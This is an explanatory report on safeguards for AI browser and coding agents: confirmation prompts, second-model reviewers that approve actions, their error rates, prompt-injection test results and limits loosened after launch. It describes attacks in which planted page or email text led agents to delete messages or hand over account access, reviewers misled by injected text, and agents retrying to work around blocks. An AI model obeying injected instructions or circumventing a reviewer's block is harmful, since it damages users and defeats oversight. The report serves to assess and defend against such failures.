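Users can catch a mistake at a confirmation prompt only if the prompt shows the detail that is wrong. OpenAI published two examples from Operator. In one, the agent had drafted an email requesting a password reset and asked whether to send it, naming the recipient, which was the most important fact. In the other, it had selected all the emails under a Gmail label for GitHub notifications and asked whether to delete them. That prompt identified the label but not how many emails it contained or whether the user could recover them, although a screenshot accompanied each prompt.

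A good confirmation prompt shows the recipient, the cost, what data will leave the user's control, and whether the user can undo the action. The examples below are invented.

| Action | Vague prompt | Useful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Send the update to the members? | Send "New venue" to these 12 addresses? One, j.hart@example.com, is not on the club's list. You cannot recall the email. |
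| Delete messages | Delete the selected emails? | Move 1,240 emails labelled "GitHub notifications" to the trash? You can restore them for 30 days. |
| Submit a form | Submit the form? | Send your name, date of birth and home address to quotes.example? You may not be able to have them deleted. |
| Book a table | Confirm the booking? | Book a table for six on Friday 12 June at 19:00? Cancelling after Thursday costs £60. |

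The full email address matters because the agent may be mistaken about the recipient. If it has confused two people called Hart, it will describe the recipient as "Hart from the club", and the description will look correct. Ordinary software, not the agent, should therefore take the address, amount and attachments directly from the pending action. This also helps against prompt injection, because an agent following an attacker's instructions may describe the action in the attacker's words.

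A confirmation prompt that reproduces a whole form is accurate but slow to read, and the user may skip it. A prompt is more useful if it puts anything unusual at the top, such as a new recipient or a price higher than the one the user mentioned. For the club's twelve emails, a single prompt that shows the shared text once and lists the addresses is easier to check than twelve separate prompts, and it still specifies exactly what the agent may send.

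The confirmation prompt should also come immediately before the action. If the user approves a hotel at £90 and the price rises to £140 on the next page, the approval no longer covers the booking. Software can tie each approval to the recipient, amount and data shown, and make the agent ask again if any of them changes.

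## Letting a second model approve actions

A provider can have a second model approve or block proposed actions before they run, instead of asking the user about every risky step. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all designed such a reviewer. The reviewers differ mainly in how much of the web page they read, which affects both the mistakes they make and the attacks that work against them.

### Why providers use a reviewing model

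Most of the published evidence comes from coding agents, which ask for approval before they run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode, the reviewing system in Claude Code, blocked 89% of the same commands.

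Users of a browser agent may do better than the testers, who had nothing of their own to lose. A shell command can also be harder to understand than a prompt about an email. However, the testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

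People who tire of approval prompts may also switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode with no approvals. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" without asking. Having a second model review actions, even imperfectly, is better for these users than having no check.

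Reviewers also let agents work alone for longer, which is a large part of their commercial appeal. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with OpenAI's reviewer than with manual approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default.

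### Three designs

| | Claude in Chrome's "Automatically approve" | OpenAI's auto-review | Google's User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | The proposed action, the user's request and the latest screenshot | Messages, tool calls and their results, and the exact request for approval | Metadata about the proposed action |
| What it can block | Any action it judges unsafe | Actions that would otherwise need the user's approval | Any action that does not serve the user's goal |
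| What follows a block | Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user | Codex looks for a safer way or asks the user | The planner revises its plan |
| Can the user switch it off? | Yes, by choosing another mode | Yes, by choosing another mode | Google describes no switch |

Claude in Chrome's newer side panel defaults to "Automatically approve". The check looks for problems such as attempts to steal data or signs of prompt injection. As of November 2026, Anthropic could keep the screenshot in its record of the check. Users can instead choose "Manually approve" from a menu in the chat box, and the side panel keeps that choice for later sessions.

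Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that the check does not cover connector tools the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. For example, if a user always allows the mail connector to send messages, Claude would check an email before sending it through the webmail page but might send the same email through the connector unchecked. Anthropic also warns that desktop control lacks the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools.

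OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox and needs approval for most things outside it. With auto-review, a separate Codex agent answers these requests instead of the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. For browsing, the documentation lists only requests to open a new website or domain. It doesn't mention clicks and typing on a site the agent may already use, so the reviewer may never see a message the agent posts there. OpenAI's November 2026 page for administrators uses the broader term "eligible browser actions" without defining it. Administrators can turn the review off for all browsing or for particular sites. Requests to use a desktop application still go to the user.

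A user can overrule auto-review only for one retry of the exact action it denied. The reviewer then receives the user's approval, but it can still refuse the action if OpenAI's policy does not let users overrule that kind of denial.

Google's User Alignment Critic runs after the planner has chosen an action. According to Parker, its main job is to decide whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content. Parker does not specify what the metadata includes. It might be only the type of action and the site's address, or it might also include the button's label.

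In all three designs the agent can try again after a block. This helps when the reviewer was wrong, but it also lets the agent look for a way around a correct decision. OpenAI therefore instructs Codex not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, and the software ends Codex's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Claude in Chrome also goes back to asking about each step after repeated blocks, and Google's planner can return control to the user, but neither company gives a number for these two products.

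### Running with no reviewer

Claude in Chrome has a third mode, "Skip all approvals", in which Claude doesn't stop to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically. Anthropic advises using it only when the user completely trusts every action, connector, file and app involved. That is hard in a browser, because the user would also have to trust pages that neither they nor Claude has read yet.

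Anthropic's safety page is less clear about this mode. It says in one place that a classifier checks every action before it runs, and in another that this screening runs in "Automatically approve". The second statement is probably accurate, since it fits the permissions guide. Anthropic also scans incoming web content for injections, and this may continue when the user skips approvals, but the documents don't say so.

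The menu offers users who are tired of prompts two ways to avoid them. "Automatically approve" lets a model make most of the user's decisions, while "Skip all approvals" removes those decisions altogether. In Claude Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the settings file in a project folder cannot turn on either auto mode or the mode without approvals. Otherwise, a stranger could share a folder that loosened the limits for anyone who opened it.

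### Whether the reviewer should read the page

Suppose a user asks an agent to return a coat to an online shop. The page has a "Continue" button, and according to the small print above it, continuing turns the refund into store credit. A reviewer that sees only a request to click "Continue" on the shop's site will probably approve it, because the click fits the task. If the reviewer can read the screenshot, it may notice the small print and block the click.

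Suppose a stranger has planted text on the page claiming that returns require sending a copy of the customer's passport to another website. A reviewer that reads this text may be misled by it, just as the agent was, but one that sees only an attempt to send a passport to an unfamiliar site has good reason to refuse.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or anything else Claude writes. Anthropic hides the rest to keep out hostile text from files and web pages, and to prevent Claude from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the hidden material, the reviewer did worse on a test of actions that went beyond the user's request. When Anthropic hid the user's messages as well, the reviewer missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked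 things users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the reviewer can't trace where a detail came from. If the user asks Claude to cancel "my order" and Claude tries to cancel order 4471, the reviewer can't determine whether Claude found that number in the user's account or guessed it.

Browsing makes this problem worse because a click at a certain point on the screen could do almost anything, while a reviewer can tell most of what a command to delete a folder will do by reading it. Anthropic presumably lets the check in Claude in Chrome see a screenshot for this reason, even though this exposes the reviewer to the same page as the agent. OpenAI's reviewer also reads tool results, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

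*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) shows that a check can work well without reading the page. Hossen built browser agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 with an open-source framework. In all 73 attack runs without a defence, planted text led the agents to give a third party access to the user's account or to register an outside address to receive its billing data. Hossen then added a check to the website's own code that compared each request with what the user's task had named before the agent started. The agents still made the forbidden request in all 70 attack runs with the check, but the website rejected every one. It accepted the request in all 73 runs in which the user had asked for that action.

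This perfect result depends on tasks that name exactly what the user is authorising. Someone who asks an agent to "finish the setup" has not named an address, so the check would refuse even a legitimate one. The check also used ordinary program code and needed the website's cooperation. A reviewing model can interpret vaguer requests but may misinterpret them.

A reviewer that ignores web pages still has to rely on some text. *Ajar* (2026) reports that Claude Code's auto mode allowed every test action when researchers put the instruction for it in the user's message. This follows from the design, since the reviewer uses the user's messages to determine what the user wants. But someone who pastes an attacker's email into a request may unintentionally give the attacker's instructions the same authority as the user's own.

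A provider can also use separate models to check content and approve actions. In Claude Code, one model scans incoming content and warns the agent about likely injections, while another approves actions without reading that content. Google similarly has a classifier that checks each page and can prevent actions based on text it recognises as an attack. If an attacker fools the model that reads the page, that model won't raise an alarm, but it can't approve the action, so the attacker still has to get the action past the other model.

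### How often reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can block a harmless action or allow a dangerous one, and reducing either error tends to increase the other. Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for their coding agents.

| Test | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff | 0.4% | Not measured |
| Claude Code: 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Not measured | 17% |
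| Claude Code: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Not measured | 5.7% |
| Codex: real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved | 0.9% | Not measured |
| Codex: synthetic actions that exceeded the user's request | Not measured | 9.7% |
| Codex: synthetic prompt injections, three types of attack | Not measured | 0.7% |

The 0.9% for Codex may include some correct decisions, because staff can approve an action they should have refused. The companies also used different test cases, so the table does not show which reviewer is better.

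Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. A fast first stage flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second stage reconsiders only those actions. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of actions wrongly allowed in the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

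In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Browser agents seem likely to have the same problem, since a user who asks an agent to "sort out my hotel bookings" may or may not want it to cancel one.

When dangerous actions are rare, even a low rate of wrong blocks can produce more false alarms than real catches. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer has Anthropic's error rates, wrongly blocking 0.4% of harmless actions and missing 17% of dangerous ones. In 10,000 actions, it would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. About five out of six blocks would be mistakes, which explains why the providers let the agent try another route before they involve the user.

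Auto mode does worse on harder tests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test with 128 scenarios, in which ambiguous requests left it unclear how much the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 19.8% of the actions that were within it. Some of the excessive actions got through because auto mode does not review every action. For example, it lets Claude edit files inside the project without a check. But even when the reviewer did check an excessive action, it allowed it 70.3% of the time. These figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real sessions, but they show how much a reviewer's accuracy depends on the clarity of the request.

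The specific rates can't be applied to browsing, because the reviewer in Claude Code mostly judges written commands and sees no tool results, while the one in Claude in Chrome judges clicks with the help of a screenshot. Programmers can also often restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can recall an email once it reaches a stranger's inbox. Anthropic says it tested the Chrome check extensively, with outside experts who tried to get dangerous actions past it, but its help pages give no error rates.

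Some satisfied users of auto mode don't let it approve messages. Vorwerck reports that an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set it not to approve Slack messages or emails because he does not want Claude to communicate with other people for him. Sending messages is a small part of programming but a large part of what people do in a browser.

### What the prompt-injection tests measured

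Before the August 2025 pilot of its browser extension, Anthropic tested Claude against 123 attack cases covering 29 scenarios. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, a malicious email led Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. Anthropic ran the tests in an autonomous mode, so users had little chance to stop an attack at a confirmation prompt. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

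Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic described the pilot as a way to find remaining weaknesses before a wider release.

The figure on Anthropic's 2026 help page, less than 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8, is about 140 times lower than the earlier 11.2%. Claude has very probably become harder to attack, but we can't tell by how much from these two figures because the tests differed. The earlier test used 123 cases that Anthropic had designed for the pilot, while the later one combined attack techniques already known to be effective. Anthropic had also changed the model and the safeguards. The help page does not state how many attacks the later test included, whether Claude could ask the user for help, or exactly what counted as a success.

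A success rate of 0.08% is also less reassuring when an attacker can make many attempts. If the rate were exactly 0.08% and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeded would be

1 − (1 − 0.0008)^1000 = 1 − 0.9992^1000 ≈ 0.55.

This is a 55% chance. An attacker who posts the same text where thousands of agents will read it can fail nearly every time and still succeed against some of them.

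Real attempts are not independent, and an average success rate can hide large differences between attacks. Suppose one attack in 1,000 works 80% of the time and the others never work. The average is still 0.08%, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed against most of the agents that read it. A provider would give a clearer picture by also publishing the success rate of the most successful attack in its test.

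An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs allows a more direct comparison of modes. The testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times against each model. They did not share the scenarios with Anthropic, and they had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not part of the comparison.

| Models, July 2026 | With a reviewing model | Without approvals or a reviewing model |
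|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own, leaving the reviewer almost nothing to catch, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode adds. Auto-review appears to have helped GPT-5.6 Sol considerably, although part of the improvement may come from Codex's sandbox, which was absent in the mode without approvals. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review soon afterwards, and Anthropic notes that this could change the results.

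Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, and the evidence is weaker than 720 separate attacks would provide because each scenario was repeated ten times. Trajectory Labs also used its own software to connect every model to the browser and did not test the safeguards built into OpenAI's and Anthropic's Chrome extensions, so the results apply more to the models and their coding tools than to the browser products people use.

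### Who ran the tests and what remains undisclosed

Most of these results come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic ran the pilot tests and the test behind the 0.08% figure, and OpenAI measured its own reviewer. A provider knows its product best and can test it before release, but it chooses the attacks and decides which results to publish.

Outside testers have had more access to coding agents. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, worked with Anthropic on attacks against auto mode and shared some of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had withheld some attacks for the second round, and auto mode caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen. Auto mode also began to miss about 2% of the attacks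 it had caught before.

For several limits on browser agents, the providers' documents give no test results at all.

| Limit | What the provider has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Google's User Alignment Critic | Google tests its defences with automated attacks but gives no success rates |
| Claude in Chrome's check on each action | Anthropic mentions internal and outside testing but gives no error rates |
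| Claude in Chrome's ban on purchases and other prohibited actions | No test of how often Claude obeys it |
| OpenAI's automatic review of new sites | No error rates for browsing |
| Anthropic's blocks on categories of sites | A warning that the lists are probably incomplete, but no estimate of how many sites they miss |

The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found that such gaps are common. Leon Staufer, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, led the latest edition, which draws on public information and correspondence with developers (University of Cambridge, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*). It covers products available by December 2025. Free Malaysia Today reported the findings in February 2026 in *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents*.

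The *2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries (56%), compared with 227 of 1,350 entries (17%) across all subjects. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents had disclosed no internal safety results, and no information about third-party testing was available for 23 agents. Developers were evidently much more willing to describe what their agents could do than how they had tested them for safety. The index also found that browser agents worked with high autonomy and gave users limited opportunity to intervene during a task.

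The AI Agent Index found published safety evaluations of agent behaviour for only four of the 13 agents with the greatest autonomy: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. An outside test may not cover the risk in question. For ChatGPT agent, the index lists outside testing by SecureBio, which examined biological risks, while the prompt-injection results came from OpenAI's internal datasets.

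Outsiders can examine OpenAI's auto-review more easily than Anthropic's auto mode because OpenAI publishes the code and default policy. Researchers can read the rules and test changes to them. Anthropic has not released the source code for auto mode, so *Ajar* could measure it only by running Claude Code and recording which actions auto mode allowed. The same method would work for Claude in Chrome or auto browse, using invented accounts and a website the tester controls. However, the tester might not be able to tell whether the model, the reviewer or another safeguard had stopped an attack.

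## Loosening a limit after launch

A help page or a test result describes an agent on one date, and providers often change the limits afterwards. ChatGPT's cloud browser could not sign in to any website when OpenAI launched it in July 2026, but 47 days later it could sign in. A change like this may be sensible, but an auditor should ask what replaces the old limit, what test supports the change, whether users and administrators can keep the old rule, and whether the provider told anyone.

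### Six changes and their dates

| Old rule | New rule | When it changed | Stated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser could not sign in to websites | It can sign in to some of them | 25 August 2026 | A secure sign-in form and a check for phishing |
| The cloud browser could not complete payments | It can, after the user confirms | By 25 August 2026 | Confirmation in the chat |
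| Claude in Chrome could not open financial sites | It asks for permission first | Between 26 August 2025 and 31 October 2026 | The permission prompt |
| The agent in Atlas could not download files | The agent in the ChatGPT desktop app can | July 2026 | None specific to downloads |
| ChatGPT agent paused on sensitive sites if the user stopped watching | The cloud browser keeps working on signed-in sites after the user leaves | 25 August 2026 | None |
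| Claude's side panel had no stated default for approvals | "Automatically approve" is the default in the Cowork version | By 26 August 2026 | A model that checks each action |

The dates for the cloud browser come from OpenAI's release notes, which also record the launch of ChatGPT Work on 9 July. The range for financial sites is long because the record has a gap. Anthropic announced the block in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* in August 2025, and by 31 October 2026 its safety page described a permission prompt instead.

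The rows on downloads and watch mode compare a retired product with a later one, so OpenAI may never have lifted either limit within a single product. The effect is much the same for someone who followed OpenAI's advice to move from Atlas to the desktop app.

### What replaced the old limits

The sign-in form protects the password, but the July rule also kept the agent out of the user's accounts. Keeping the contents of those accounts safe now depends on the model's resistance to attacks, the user's site permissions and the confirmation prompts.

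OpenAI removed one of its two safeguards on payments. In July, it barred payments and also told users that ChatGPT would ask before making a financial commitment. Without the bar, the confirmation prompt has to work every time. In August, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would "always ask", but GPT-5.6 Sol's score for confirming financial transactions, published in July, was 0.98, slightly short of that.

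The loss of watch mode is easier to miss because it happened in two steps. When OpenAI introduced watch mode for ChatGPT agent in 2025, it said it might revisit the safeguard. The cloud browser could work unattended from the start, but in July 2026 it had no signed-in accounts, which were the main reason for watch mode. OpenAI then added sign-in and invited users to "hand off a task and step away while it keeps working".

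On the same day, OpenAI let Plus and Pro subscribers set up tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives. If such a task covers all incoming mail, anyone who knows the address can start the agent and supply some of the text it reads. Actions that need approval still wait for the user, but an auditor who assessed sign-in, unattended work and email triggers separately could miss what they allow together.

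Anthropic replaced its block on financial sites with a prompt, which protects only users who read it. When the pilot began, SiliconANGLE (2025) warned that users would tend to ignore the extension's confirmations, which it called "automation bias". Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude still asks about financial sites in "Skip all approvals" mode. In December 2026, Anthropic still strongly advised against using the extension to manage financial accounts, so part of the old limit remains as unenforced advice.

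OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists downloads as an improvement over Atlas, alongside multiple tabs and account login, but describes no new safeguard against malicious files. The desktop browser asks the user to approve a site, but approving a site does not make its files safe.

### What tests support the changes

To support automatic approval, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes attacks by professional testers and reports how often they succeeded. The relevant safeguards are the probes, Anthropic's name for detectors that scan web content for injections, and the model that checks each action.

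| Model and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no added safeguards | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with the strongest safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, with current probes and the action check | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5, with current probes and the action check | 0.3% |

Most of the improvement between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 came from the model itself, which cut the attack success rate by more than three quarters without added safeguards. The November 2025 probes made almost no difference against these attacks. The current safeguards stopped the remaining attacks on Opus 5, but Anthropic did not report how much the probes and the action check each contributed. It says the successful attacks on Fable 5 were all in low-severity scenarios.

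These figures are hard to compare with those from the 2025 pilot. Anthropic reasonably retired the pilot's evaluation because no attack in it succeeded against the newest models, even without the added safeguards. Anthropic also changed how it grades results, because the earlier grading model was no longer available. The new method produces fewer false positives, so it could lower the measured attack success rate even if Claude had not changed. However, Anthropic reran Opus 4.5 under the new method, which makes the comparison between models fairer.

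The evaluation also covers only part of what changed, because it measured only injections. Users who approve actions themselves also have a chance to catch Claude's own mistakes.

The other changes have less published evidence to support them. OpenAI says it tests the cloud browser for prompt injection, phishing and unintended actions, but it gives no results on the help page. Anthropic has not linked any test to the change on financial sites, although a test of prompt injection on banking pages would be an obvious one to publish.

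### Who can keep the old rule

Claude's users can switch back to manual approval, but they can't get back the option to approve a plan once and let Claude carry out the whole workflow within it. The Chrome extension gained that option in November 2025, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, but the Cowork side panel doesn't have it. The side panel's manual mode asks before each action, with an option to allow everything on a site, so a user who liked approving plans has to accept either more prompts or broader permissions.

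OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, explains that a user of its desktop app has to enable auto-review or full access in the settings before either appears in the menu. Enabling a mode does not select it or alter existing chats. Someone who never opens the settings therefore keeps the stricter rule in OpenAI's app, but gets the looser one in Claude's side panel. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's modes cover local work such as editing files and running commands.

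The cloud browser has no single setting that restores the limits of July 2026. A user can get close by never signing in, declining every payment and blocking sensitive sites individually. The site blocks stay in place, but the user has to refuse sign-ins and payments each time ChatGPT asks.

Since 18 December 2025, Anthropic has let administrators blocklist sites, which can restore the ban on financial sites for a whole organisation. The help pages for the extension describe no equivalent for individual subscribers. OpenAI lets administrators block downloads. For connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* states that an employee's saved approval does not override workspace restrictions, and that some permanent approvals are unavailable in managed workspaces.

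### Which changes the providers announced

OpenAI announced sign-in under its own heading in the release notes. It mentioned payments only as an example of an action that would need confirmation, so a reader could easily miss that the earlier ban on them had ended. Anthropic announced automatic approval in a blog post and told users they could turn it off.

The change on financial sites is the least well documented. Anthropic's release notes from August to December 2025 list new models, image uploads and saved prompts, but not this change. Anthropic may have made it later or announced it elsewhere.

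Providers also tend to overwrite their help pages. In July, OpenAI's page described the limits on sign-in and payment as applying "at launch", which warned readers that they might not last. The November version describes sign-in without mentioning that the rule had been reversed. Notebookcheck noticed the reversal the day after it happened, but no error or warning would have alerted someone who had judged the browser safe from the July page. Anyone who relies on a limit should save a dated copy of the page and check the rule again after each update.

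### Limits that became stricter

Other changes tightened limits. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it added monitoring for cases where an agent may have misinterpreted its instructions. The system can pause or stop the conversation so that the user can review what happened. OpenAI did not attribute this change to any incident. Notebookcheck reported that attacks demonstrated in August had worked on several AI browsers, though the cloud browser was not among them. OpenAI's release notes from that summer list no new restriction on the cloud browser in response.

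Anthropic narrowed what Claude can reach at about the same time as it made automatic approval the default. Cowork's desktop app previously needed the Chrome extension to use websites, which gave Claude access to the user's own browser. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a new, separate browser that receives nothing from the user's browser unless the user chooses to share it. The new browser is on by default, according to The Next Web's *Claude now has its own browser* (2026), though users can switch back. This default protects people who never change a setting, at least until they sign in to their accounts in the new browser.

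The limit on purchases may also have changed. During the 2025 pilot, Anthropic said Claude would ask before buying anything, and its permissions guide now lists purchases as prohibited. But when Anthropic announced the Cowork side panel in August 2026, it said Claude "still asks" before making a purchase. Because the guide and the announcement conflict, it is unclear from Anthropic's documents whether the limit became stricter.

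### Arguments for and against loosening

A cautious first version lets a provider learn from real use before loosening its limits. Anthropic argued in 2025 that internal testing could not reproduce the variety of sites people visit and requests they make in a browser. It released its browser agent to 1,000 subscribers, expanded access to 10,000 three weeks later and reached every paid plan in under four months. If the models and safeguards have improved since, keeping the original limits would inconvenience users as much as before for less benefit.

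A browser that cannot sign in to websites cannot help with most of the tasks OpenAI suggested in August, such as checking the price of an X-ray through an insurer's portal. People who need these tasks done may also work around a ban on signing in, in a less safe way.

The main worry on the other side is that commercial pressure favours loosening limits whether or not the safeguards are ready. Anthropic noted during its pilot that rival browser agents were already appearing, although it gave this as a reason to work urgently on safety. No provider has cited competition as its reason for relaxing any of the limits in the table, but the incentive exists. Providers also find out sooner when a limit is too strict than when it is too loose, because a customer who runs into a limit can complain or switch to a rival that day, while a leak caused by a missing limit may take months to surface and be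 hard to trace to the agent.

Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic has a good reason to keep its test attacks secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but it could let an outside laboratory run both the old and new evaluations and report the results.

Willison (2025) raises a more fundamental objection in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, where he strongly expected that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed" and could not be made safe. On this view, a low success rate for known attacks is a poor reason to loosen a limit, because attackers will look for new attacks. Anthropic's results partly support this, since the best safeguards of November 2025 did little against the attacks it collected later. But newer models resist those same attacks far better, which suggests the problem can be reduced.

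Loosening seems easiest to defend when the new safeguard covers the same harm as the old limit, as the sign-in form does for passwords.

### Purchases without individual approval

OpenAI has announced plans to loosen one restriction. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase through the wallet still needs a security check, but Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the company aims to give agents more control eventually. Users would set spending limits, product categories and time periods beforehand, with additional safeguards, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026). In June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) described similar plans for spending caps and merchant restrictions.

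A spending cap limits the total an agent can spend, which individual approval does not. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $200 a month on groceries for three months. If ordinary program code enforces the cap, the agent cannot spend more than $600, even if it malfunctions. A fingerprint check sets no maximum, because the user might approve a mistaken $900 order. But the cap would still let the agent order the wrong groceries every week until the user noticed. The two work well together, for example with a fingerprint required for any order above $50.

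Users may be tempted to drop the approvals after a series of correct purchases. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT* quotes Forestell, a Visa executive, who imagines someone approving a thousand purchases before the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" Even if all thousand were correct, the true error rate could still be about 0.3%, or one purchase in 330. They would also be weak evidence of how the agent handles prompt injection if none of the shops had contained an attack. Someone who agrees to stop checking should set the spending cap at an amount they can afford to lose.

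## What contracts can do that built-in limits cannot

A spending cap works regardless of why the user is buying something, but many of the rules that providers want can't be enforced this way. For example, whether a product review is honest may depend on whether the reviewer ever used the product, which an agent can't determine from the page. Providers cover such cases in their usage policies. Their terms and help pages also partly determine who bears the loss when an agent does something nobody wanted.

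### What the current policies require

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. OpenAI bans "circumventing our safeguards", along with fraud, spam, impersonation and real-money gambling. It also forbids users to automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as housing, insurance, credit and medicine. This rule seems to cover some ordinary errands, such as cancelling a health insurance policy on the insurer's website, which could leave someone without treatment. Users who break the rules may lose access but can appeal.

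Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed, and forbids users to bypass Anthropic's guardrails without authorisation, produce fake reviews, or get around other platforms' guardrails or terms. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* adds examples for agents, including click farming, manipulating online polls and running several accounts to evade detection. Anthropic may respond to a suspected breach with a warning, slower service, suspension or termination.

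Google uses its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy partly as the standard for a built-in limit. Google says auto browse has safeguards to help Gemini recognise tasks that may violate the policy and avoid acting on them.

### Purchases the user never approved

Google makes users of auto browse responsible for "mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". Anthropic holds users responsible for browser actions that Claude "performed on your behalf", including purchases. OpenAI's Usage Policies contain no comparable sentence about an agent's mistakes.

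Suppose a user asks an agent to compare kettles, and it orders one for £60 without the user's approval. Google's clause plainly covers this. Anthropic's clause is less clear if hidden text on a web page caused the order, because the user could argue that Claude was acting for the attacker.

Even a clear clause binds only the user and the provider, not the shop or the bank. The shop's returns policy and consumer law determine whether it must take the kettle back. The rules for unauthorised payments determine whether the bank must refund the payment, and the bank might argue that the user authorised the agent by signing it in.

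The providers' own statements may help the user. OpenAI says that ChatGPT "will ask you for confirmation" before it makes a payment in the cloud browser, so a user can point to a specific assurance if ChatGPT pays without asking. Google says only that Gemini "may ask" the user to take over a financial transaction, which gives the user less to rely on. It is uncertain whether statements on a help page bind the company. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also provide for arbitration of disputes, so many disagreements about agents may never lead to a public judgment.

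The courts have not settled who is responsible for an agent's actions. In August 2026 an American appeals court held that the user, not the agent's maker, probably "accesses" a website when the agent visits it. But the court was interpreting anti-hacking laws, and its ruling does not establish that the user has agreed to everything the agent buys. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports an industry association's complaint that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does.

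### How the two instruments differ

| | Built-in limit | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | Before the action | Mostly afterwards, once the provider finds a breach |
| Whom it binds | The agent, whoever is instructing it, but only in that product | The user or developer, often across all of the provider's services |
| What it can take into account | What software, a model or the user can tell at that moment | Purpose, consent and evidence that appears later |
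| How a failure comes to light | Logs, tests or a user who notices the damage | Automated detection, human review and complaints |
| Cost to legitimate users | Everyone meets the limit, including people with a good reason to pass it | Little, unless the provider wrongly suspends an account |
| Who can change it | The provider, and sometimes the user or an administrator, often without notice | The provider; OpenAI gave 30 days' notice of its latest change |

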